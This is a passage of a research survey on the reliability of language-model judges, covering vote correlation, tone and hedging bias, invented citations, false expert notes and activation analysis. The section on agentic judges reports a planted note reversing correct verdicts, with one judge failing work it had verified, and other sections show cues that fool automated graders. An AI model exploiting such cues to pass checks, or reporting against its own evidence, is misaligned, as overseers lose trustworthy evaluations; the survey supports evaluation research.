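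The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people cannot explain the gap. The answers came from GPT-2, a small, early model, and most were probably poor. Correlations tend to be low when quality varies little, so the same judges might do better on a more varied set. The experiment still shows that a judge can give repeatable scores without agreeing with people.

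The question put to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three judges to rate explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were little better than chance at identifying which explanations would help the person succeed next time, or which were faithful to the decision. One judge, Luna, did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. It then rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 96% of the time.

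### Why extra votes add little

An obvious remedy for an unreliable verdict is to collect several and take the majority. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time.

Repeated votes from one model are far from independent. Yang and colleagues estimated that on LLMBar, errors had a correlation of about 0.7 across repeated MiniMax votes and at least 0.94 across repeated Qwen3 votes. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the majority vote in the example an accuracy of about 81%, so four extra calls would add less than one percentage point. Using the measured correlation instead of assuming independence reduced the typical error of their predictions for single-model juries on LLMBar from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8.

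Combining different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors also overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

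All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best.

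Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. The judges called sentences contradictory much more often than people did, and they may have shared a stricter definition of the word. But the panel also amounted to about two independent judges when the task was to pick the better of two answers.

When judges make some of the same errors, their votes can make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues show that a study can reach a different conclusion if it treats every vote as independent than if it treats each pair as one observation.

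Yang and colleagues also let two judges debate for up to three rounds. When the weakest judge debated a much stronger one, the final verdicts were up to 31.7 points more accurate than those after the first round. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

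### Do the stated reasons explain the verdict?

An LLM judge's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. In the etiquette example, GPT-4 gave the same reasons for opposite verdicts when only the order of the answers had changed.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels can sway a judge in a similar way. In most of its experiments, five small judge models compared two summaries that said the same thing in different words. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The researchers sometimes hid the labels, swapped them or replaced them with an uninformative badge.

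One test gave the judges false labels and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same. The labels must therefore have caused most of those changes.

Labels could also affect an explanation without affecting the verdict. When Mistral 7B's verdict stayed the same, about 43% of its explanations still leaned towards the label's description. The share was 25–35% for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 10% for the other three judges. These figures depend on how well software compared the meanings of the texts. The paper also reports that explanations changed drastically when the verdict did not, but its formula implies that the old and new explanations had almost opposite meanings, which is hard to believe.

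Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to make the judge collect evidence first. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and cannot change them later. It then scores the summaries using only these notes and gives its verdict last. With this procedure, the judges changed only 5–22% of their verdicts after learning the true labels.

That improvement may be smaller than it looks. With the labels hidden, judges using the new procedure called 82–94% of these pairs a tie, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie is the right verdict for two summaries with the same content, but a judge that declares so many ties also expresses fewer preferences that could be reversed. The study covers only summaries and small judge models, and reports no margins of error. A harder test would use pairs in which one summary is better and check whether the judge still picks it.

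## Are language-model judges swayed by confidence and citations?

An LLM judge still sees an answer's tone and citations when researchers hide the writer's name. Tests with different versions of the same answer show that many judges penalise hedging, some heavily, but few seem to reward phrases like "I'm sure". The size of the penalty depends on the judge, the hedge's wording and whether the judge sees one answer or two.

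### Single answers, with a reference to check

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces a benchmark called EMBER. Its first part contains 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing chatbot. People had already marked each answer as right or wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to make two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a weakener, and checked the results by hand. They took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from the lists in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

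Five judges saw a question, a reference answer and one version of the answer being judged, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Tone should matter very little here, because the judge only has to check the answer against the reference. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthener | Right, weakener | Wrong, plain | Wrong, weakener |
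|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |

All five judges accepted fewer right answers in the hedged version. The drop was small for three of them, but it was 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 47 for Llama 3 8B. The judges also accepted fewer wrong answers, so hedging made them stricter overall. Since most of the answers were right, this strictness usually lowered their accuracy. Across all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 90% on the plain versions and 80% on the hedged ones.

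The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that slightly favored hedged answers. This is probably a mistake, because the main results seem to swap GPT-4-turbo's figures for right and wrong answers. The row above combines the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions, which show a penalty of about three points for hedging.

Every judge accepted slightly fewer right answers with a strengthener than without one. Plain answers did best and hedged answers worst, the same order as in human preference data and OpenAssistant's reward model.

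The penalty also varied with the system that wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of New Bing's correct answers fell by only 6.6 percentage points, from 88.9% to 82.3%, and the paper does not explain why this drop was smaller.

### Pairs with one right answer

The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a subtly wrong one. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, had no reference answer, and could not declare a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer, averaged over the two orders.

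| Judge | Both plain | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |

Llama 3 8B picked the right answer less often than chance when only that answer contained a hedge, but it scored very well when only the wrong answer did. A test in which hedged answers are usually wrong can therefore hide a strong bias against hedging.

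The researchers also measured how much weakeners could change a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of its comparisons against the weaker one. After the researchers added weakeners to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. It went from about 60 Elo points ahead to about 210 behind, although the content of its answers had not changed. Real models hedge only some of their answers, so the effect on an actual leaderboard would normally be smaller.

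The EMBER paper tested two changes to Llama 3 70B's prompt. One warned the judge that expressions of certainty or doubt might be deceiving, and the other told it to reason before giving a verdict. When the judge compared two answers, hedging the right one lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points with the original prompt, 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. When it judged single answers, hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points with the original prompt, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. These single-answer results do not support the paper's conclusion that both changes made the judge more robust.

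### The same task with human judges

To see whether people make the same mistake, the researchers gave 100 of the single answers to nine people, along with the reference answers. Three people judged the plain versions, three the strengthened ones and three the hedged ones. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

With 300 judgments of each version, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly five points. People were therefore probably less affected than GPT-4o, which lost ten points of accuracy on the full set. But the test was too small to detect a penalty of two or three points. The three people judging hedged answers also agreed with one another somewhat less, with a kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.79 for plain answers.

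The lack of a reference answer may explain why tone swayed the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o's result is harder to explain this way, because the model had the reference answer and still rejected many right answers.

### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty in other languages. They wrote short answers to factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and each answer had an "assertive" version, which was a plain statement without words added for emphasis, and a hedged version, which used mild phrases such as "I think" and "probably". GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and had a reference answer to check them against.

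In a pilot with five questions and 80 answers, the judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. If the pilot was balanced like the final test, these are 19 and 12 answers out of 20. When the researchers read through the errors, they found that some of the hedging templates, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous. The judge could plausibly have misread them and rejected the answers for their apparent meaning rather than their tone.

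Datta and Baitalik rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The penalty disappeared, and the judge was right about 99.8% of both the assertive and the hedged answers. Seven of its ten errors had nothing to do with tone and came from one question, for which the benchmark counted "Moon" as right and "Luna" as wrong.

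The faulty templates were probably an important cause of the pilot result, but the study can't show that they were the only cause, because the researchers changed the templates and the questions at the same time. The Hindi templates also could not have caused all the rejections. The judge rejected eight correct hedged answers, and a balanced pilot would have had only five in Hindi.

### Why the two studies disagree

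EMBER found a hedging penalty for single answers, but the repaired multilingual test did not. Neither study used the other's judges or answers, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

The most likely reason is the wording of EMBER's hedges. "I think" and "probably" weaken a claim without casting much doubt on it, but about a quarter of EMBER's weakeners are "I don't know", "seems unlikely", "not be entirely accurate" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". In one of its examples, the answer says it cannot provide a definitive answer and then names a television character. A judge could reasonably read such a sentence as a refusal, or read "seems unlikely" as a denial of the right answer. When a judge responds "No" to an answer with one of these phrases, the verdict may reflect a change in meaning as well as tone bias.

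The difficulty of the answers could also matter, because EMBER's answers came from chatbots and were sometimes harder to match to the reference answer than the multilingual test's short templates. If tone mattered mainly in difficult cases, GPT-4o should have penalised hedging less on the easier of EMBER's two question sets, but it penalised it more. On the easier set, it accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's right answers in plain form and 76.7% of the hedged versions, compared with 86.0% and 70.1% on the harder set.

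The studies also used different judges. EMBER's results show that similar models can react very differently to the same hedge, so GPT-4o-mini might be unusually robust. Datta and Baitalik tested only that judge, with one prompt, and had not completed a comparison with human judges.

### Why comparing two answers magnifies tone

In the multilingual test, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, showed a very strong preference when it saw two answers together. The prompt asked which answer was more correct and allowed a tie.

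| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge should have declared a tie, but it chose the assertive one in 99.7% of pairs. When only the hedged answer was right, it chose the assertive wrong answer in just 2 of 1,280 pairs, so assertiveness worked mainly as a tie-breaker.

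Tone can decide a judge's comparisons between two answers without changing the same judge's pass/fail verdicts on single answers. Suppose the judge internally scores an answer 10 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts 0.2 for hedging. If it passes anything above 5, a hedged right answer passes with 9.8. In a comparison, that answer always loses to a plain right answer, which scores 10, but still beats a plain wrong one, which scores 0. The penalty changes a pass/fail verdict only if it is large enough to move the answer across the threshold, while any penalty can decide a comparison between otherwise equal answers.

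This model doesn't fit the pairs of wrong answers, because it predicts that the plain one would always win, yet the judge called 89% of these pairs a tie. Datta and Baitalik suggest that a plain right answer may look more like the short reference answer. That would explain why the preference was so much stronger when both answers were right, since neither wrong answer resembles the reference. They also cite work by Jeong and colleagues, who argue that comparisons encourage judges to rely on noticeable but superficial differences.

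EMBER's results are consistent with judges using hedging as a tie-breaker when they can't tell which answer is better. Every EMBER pair had one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge that recognised the mistake didn't need a tie-breaker. The judges that were worst at finding the right answer in plain pairs were also the most affected by hedging. However, GPT-4o penalised hedging more in single answers than in pairs.

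The tie-breaker matters most when two models are about equally accurate. Suppose two models answer the same 90% of questions correctly, but one always hedges and the other never does. If the judge behaved as GPT-4o-mini did, and each tie counted as half a win, the model that never hedges would win about 95% of the comparisons. Someone reading that result would probably think it was far more accurate.

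Preferring the plain answer is a mistake here because the judge's task was to compare correctness, not usefulness, and it could choose a tie. However, the results come from short factual answers, where a hedge is a large part of the text, so one "probably" may have much less effect in a long explanation.

### Confident wording and invented sources

An answer can also gain credibility by naming a source. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to test how 11 LLM judges and seven reward models respond to both kinds of cue. This Zhou is not the researcher who led the reliance experiments.

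The benchmark starts with pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences. For the assertiveness test, a language model rewrote the better answer to be less assertive and the worse one to be more assertive. For the authority test, the model removed or weakened references to sources in the better answer and added them to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed, leaving 351 for assertiveness and 380 for authority.

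In the paper's example, the assertive version of a false claim is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." The authority version attributes the same claim to volume 4 of a book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. The judge might identify the book as invented but could not look it up in this test.

The benchmark's bias rate counts how often a cue turns a correct verdict into a wrong one:

bias rate = pairs judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before the rewrite

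If a judge gets 80 pairs right at first and then gets 8 of those wrong after the rewrite, its bias rate is 10%. Leaving out the pairs it got wrong at first helps separate bias from lack of knowledge. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Type | Authority cue | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | General model | 5.6% | 10.3% |
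| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | General model | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Model trained to judge | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| Prometheus 7B | Model trained to judge | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | Reward model | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | Reward model | 12.4% | 28.1% |

Assertive wording affected 17 of the 18 judges more than authority cues did. Authority cues still influenced the stronger judges, reversing about one in ten of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts. In Yin and colleagues (2026), by contrast, judges that had received no warning did far worse on invented citations than on assertive wording. Probably neither kind of cue is consistently stronger, because the result depends on how convincing the invented source is and how much the researchers change the tone.

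The assertiveness test also changes both answers at once, so a judge could reverse its verdict because the better answer now sounds doubtful or because the worse one now sounds certain. EMBER separates these effects and suggests that doubt has the larger effect, but JudgeBiasBench cannot confirm this.

The bias rate also includes reversals that have little to do with bias. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The rate counts only the first group. If the rewriting sometimes changed close verdicts at random, even an unbiased judge would have a rate above zero, which matters most for the judges with the lowest rates.

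### Reward models and an overcorrection

The two best reward models in JudgeBiasBench, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were about as resistant to the two cues as the best LLM judges. The other five reward models had bias rates of 18.6% to 28.1% for assertive wording. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore avoid a strong dependence on tone. The paper attributes the Skywork models' resistance to their larger and more carefully filtered training data, though the models differ in other ways.

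The Llama-based Skywork model and the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model were about equally accurate before the rewrites, choosing the better answer in 83.0% and 83.1% of pairs. But assertive wording reversed the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model's correct verdicts more than three times as often as the Skywork model's.

The researchers then trained judges on pairs in which a flawed answer had a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. The overall bias rate of an LLM judge based on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. A reward model built on the same base model had a rate of 12.2% with this approach, compared with 33.3% with ordinary training.

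These gains may partly reflect a new bias in the opposite direction. The trained LLM judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but 77.4% of the rewritten ones, although the rewriting was supposed to make them harder. The reward model's accuracy also rose, from 75.5% on the original pairs to 80.5% on the rewritten ones. In most of the tests, only the worse answer has the misleading feature, so a judge can score well by penalizing it. Such a judge might mark down a right answer for sounding confident or citing a genuine source. A fairer test would put the feature in the better answer in half of the pairs.

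### A false report from an expert

A judge that can't look up a source may have to take it on trust. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could check the evidence themselves. These judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could read a full record of the agent's actions, run code, query databases and inspect files.

The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached a particular verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. They tested four judges, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five sets of tasks. They compared the majority of three verdicts given with the note to the majority of three given without it, and used automatic tests to determine which verdicts were correct. The false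 note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the tasks.

In one case, the agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work, stating 0.99 confidence in its verdict. Given a similar note that the agent had definitely failed, the judge ran the same kind of checks and found the same 200 records. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and failed the work, stating 0.70 confidence in that verdict.

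Brown and colleagues used other models to classify how the judges went wrong. In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. Smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. The two Claude judges also reversed more correct verdicts when they had investigated for longer. This correlation was weak, and difficult cases may cause both longer investigations and more reversals.

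The wording of the note mattered, at least for Sonnet 4.6, the only judge tested in detail. Stating that the work contained errors had much more effect than asking the judge to check for them. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from another LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

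The note is a different kind of authority cue from a citation in an answer, because it addressed the question the judge had to decide and appeared in the judge's instructions, which models learn to follow. Giving some weight to an expert's opinion is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, but much harder to defend when the judge has just counted the records.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. The same instruction also cut helpful reversals, in which a note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against an unexpected cue. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only to 16%. The judge in the database example had already cited the right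 evidence but disregarded it.

### What changes inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what a misleading cue does inside a language model. A model processes text in layers, and the state of each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. The study compared the activations of three small and medium-sized open models as they judged the same answer with and without a misleading cue.

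They first measured how seven kinds of cue affected the scores of seven judges, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 and 0.94 points on average, depending on the judge. Favourable cues had much less effect. Adding academic-looking citations changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores by only about 0.02 points on average, but its scores rose by almost 0.8 points when a statement said the answer had been carefully revised. The citation result is further evidence that citations don't always raise a judge's scores, at least when the judge scores one answer at a time.

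Each type of cue shifted the activations in its own direction, and the pattern became clearer in the later layers. To test whether these shifts affected the scores, the researchers altered the activations directly. Adding the shift for an unfavourable cue to the activations for an ordinary answer made the judge score it as if the cue were there. When the cue was present, subtracting the shift returned the score to near its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

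The shifts can therefore cause biased scores and are not just a by-product of them. Xu and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way cues affect the score, or the way they naturally affect it. They estimated the directions from cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points, so the patterns may be less clear when a cue has a weaker effect.

The activations also partly predicted which scores would be biased. The researchers trained a simple predictor to identify answers that would lose at least one point because of a cue, then tested it on three sets of questions not used in training. Given one answer that would lose points and one that would not, it correctly identified which was which 82% of the time. A language model given only the text did so about 63% of the time. The method requires access to a judge's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic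 do not normally give their customers.

None of the seven cues was a hedge or an assertive phrase. The same method could test whether "I'm not certain" shifts a judge's activations similarly, and whether removing that shift would restore the score of a correct but hedged answer.

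## Which evaluator does better on which task?

An evaluator does well on a task when it can tell for itself whether an answer is good. Most readers can tell whether a birthday poem is good. An LLM judge can usually assess an answer to a factual question if it can answer the question correctly itself or has a reference answer, but otherwise it does badly. Even experts often disagree about the quality of professional work.

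*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared LLM judges with people on 20 datasets. The judges were reliable on some tasks, such as checking whether an answer followed instructions. But their agreement with people varied widely with the dataset, the quality being judged and the raters' expertise, so no single agreement figure can show whether an LLM judge is good enough for a new task.

### Questions the judge can't answer

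*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Graders who could see the reference answers gave each of the 1,200 responses three verdicts. The financial professionals did most of the grading, and the researchers helped with the MT-Bench questions.

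Five of the models also served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, when it graded single answers pass or fail.

| Judge | Knew the answer, no reference | Knew the answer, human reference | Got it wrong, no reference | Got it wrong, human reference |
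|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, LLM judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human-written reference helped every judge, and it helped most on those questions. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, judged better than GPT-4o did without one.

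Surprisingly, GPT-4o's kappa was higher on questions it had got wrong (0.81) than on questions it had got right (0.59). The paper's F1 scores for the two sets are almost equal, so the gap probably comes from kappa's sensitivity to how unevenly the verdicts are split.

Giving a judge its own solution as a reference, as Zheng and colleagues did in maths, can make its judgements worse if the solution is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. Without a reference, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong was higher, at 0.30.

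A correct reference matters most. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references edited to be wrong. The first two figures are close enough that an expert may only need to check a model's answer, not write one. The check is still necessary, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

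The study also tested five leading reward models on the pairs. All five did worse than the worst LLM judge that had a human-written reference. Some reward models, and some LLM judges without a reference, did no better than simple programs that measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. The comparison is a little unfair to the reward models, because they did not have the reference.

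The results probably overstate how much a reference helps. The guidelines told the human graders to treat the reference as correct, so a judge with the same reference had an advantage in matching their grades. The guidelines also warned that a model that doesn't know the answer will generally try to fool the grader with a confident wrong one, so these graders may have been more wary of confident tone than ordinary raters are.

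The judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models know more answers, so they should need a reference less often, but they will probably have the same problem when they grade questions at the limit of their ability.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's and other companies' models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Experts in each occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5 and tested it on a public set of 220 tasks.

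The automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8%. The measure gives full credit when two graders choose the same winner, half credit when only one of them declares a tie and none when they choose opposite winners. Two graders who tossed coins would score 50%, or slightly more if they sometimes declared ties. The five-point gap is therefore larger than it looks, because the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above 50%.

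These figures leave out 12 tasks that the automated grader often could not grade or was likely to grade unreliably, partly because it had no internet access and could run only Python programs. OpenAI recommends expert comparison as the main method and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

The grader agreed with experts less when judging work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers, but it may also be because strong models' work is harder to tell apart from a professional's. The general evidence for self-preference is weaker than it once seemed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that only 51% of earlier examples remained statistically significant when compared with its baseline for evaluator quality.

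The experts' preferences also reflected more than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was particularly good at accuracy. Hiding the models' names did not fully hide their identities, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

Agreement can be much higher when the evaluator checks specific requirements. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's agreement measure to pass/fail verdicts on individual criteria. Its automated judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The tasks and judges differed from GDPval's, so the criteria can't explain all of the increase in agreement. But the answer to a narrow question such as "Does the total match the spreadsheet?" depends much less on taste than the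 answer to "Which report is better?"

Even so, the automated judge disagreed with a person on 3.8% of verdicts, while two people disagreed with each other on only 0.2%. Across hundreds of criteria, those extra errors could affect the result.

### Long answers in finance and law

Long answers are harder to grade than short ones, such as the name of a capital, because they can be partly right. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, all three graders gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of answers, even though they had a reference. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear consensus, so the judges were not tested on the most disputed cases.

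A reference helps an LLM judge score some parts of a long answer more than others. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o and two people with finance backgrounds scored long answers about companies' financial reports. GPT-4o, which had both the reports and the correct answer, gave scores that correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for accuracy and for numerical correctness, but only 0.63 for whether the reports supported the answer's claims. Checking a figure against the reference is quick, but tracing every claim to its source takes more work. It is therefore risky to rely on such a judge to catch citations that merely look convincing.

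*SECQUE* (2025), a test of financial analysis, combined five scores from an LLM judge for each answer. This method was very good at identifying fully correct answers but worse at telling partly correct answers from wrong ones.

Two studies of legal work reach opposite conclusions. In *BriefMe* (2025), people rated how appropriate they found the scores that an LLM judge and human assessors gave to legal writing. The LLM judge's scores received average ratings of 4.6 and 4.9 on the study's two tasks, higher than any human assessor's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. Another model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of a committee of experienced members and judges.

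Their different methods may explain part of this. *BriefMe* asked whether a score seemed reasonable, while the Polish study compared people's grades with a model's. A score can seem reasonable to someone who would have given a different one. The *BriefMe* experiments were also small, so they are weak evidence that an LLM judge can replace a legal expert.

### The same misleading cues for people and judges

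Replacing an LLM judge with people does not necessarily stop an answer's appearance from affecting its rating. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and others, 2024) compared human and LLM judges, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites it as evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both.

People with a reference answer may still do better than LLM judges, as they probably did on hedged answers in the EMBER study. In practice, the choice is often between an LLM judge with a reference answer and hurried people without one, and no study described here compares those two directly.

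### Typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues also tested a newer alternative to LLM judges, the typed decision model. It receives a text and a question with a fixed set of options, such as "A" or "B", and returns a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Most typed decision models are language models retrained to return probabilities.

The researchers compared eight of these models with seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026. Every evaluator saw the same pairs of answers, with and without misleading cues. The researchers counted a judge as biased on a test if a cue changed clearly more than five verdicts in 100, after subtracting the number that changed when they asked the same question again.

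| | Eight typed decision models | Five LLM judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer that the dataset preferred | 65–78% | 72–80% |
| Same verdict when asked again | 90.5–100% | 90.7–98.2% |
| Biased by the order of the answers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Biased by a claim that most people prefer one answer | 5 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Biased by padding in the better answer | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Cost of 1,000 verdicts | $0.02–$0.20 | $0.31–$7.28 |

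The typical typed decision model cost 37 times less than the typical 2026 LLM judge and was about six times faster. Six of the eight typed decision models almost never changed a verdict when given the same input again. Their most obvious weakness is position bias, which developers can remove by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities, although this doubles the very small cost.

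Emotional wording affected all eight models, and the 2026 LLM judges too. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%. This drop probably exaggerates the effect of tone, because both answers in each pair were factually correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite could make it less clear, and the judge would then be right to change its verdict. The study did not test hedging or assertive wording.

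Invented citations mostly counted against the answers that contained them. Adding one to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer reduced it to 41%. Distrusting an invented citation is often sensible, and some of these were implausible. But if a test added citations only to worse answers, the higher accuracy would look like good judgment. The researchers suggest testing with real citations to see whether the models distrust those too.

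A typed decision model is also a poor independent check on an LLM judge, because the cues that changed its verdicts tended to change LLM judges' verdicts on the same prompts. The study had no human raters, so it did not test whether these prompts would also mislead people.

### When can a judge stand in for a person?

The alternative annotator test is a statistical method for deciding whether an LLM judge could replace a human rater, which an agreement rate alone does not show. Several people and the judge label the same sample of items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the other people.

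Suppose Ana, Ben and the judge mark an answer right, and Cara marks it wrong. If we leave out Cara, the judge matches both remaining people and Cara matches neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out Ana, she and the judge each match Ben but not Cara, so they tie, and the tie counts for both.

Repeating this for every item gives two shares: how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge passes against that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

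judge's share > person's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost, so it can be larger when the judge would replace expensive experts. With a share of 80% for the judge, 85% for the person and an ε of 10 percentage points, the judge passes if the sample is large enough. A judge that passes against at least half of the people may replace them.

The test treats the other raters' verdicts as the standard. If most raters accept a confident claim that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu, a judge that also accepts it will pass, and a judge that correctly rejects it may fail. The test is also easier to pass when raters often disagree. It is therefore most useful when the raters are well qualified and can check the answers. A pass applies only to items like those in the sample.

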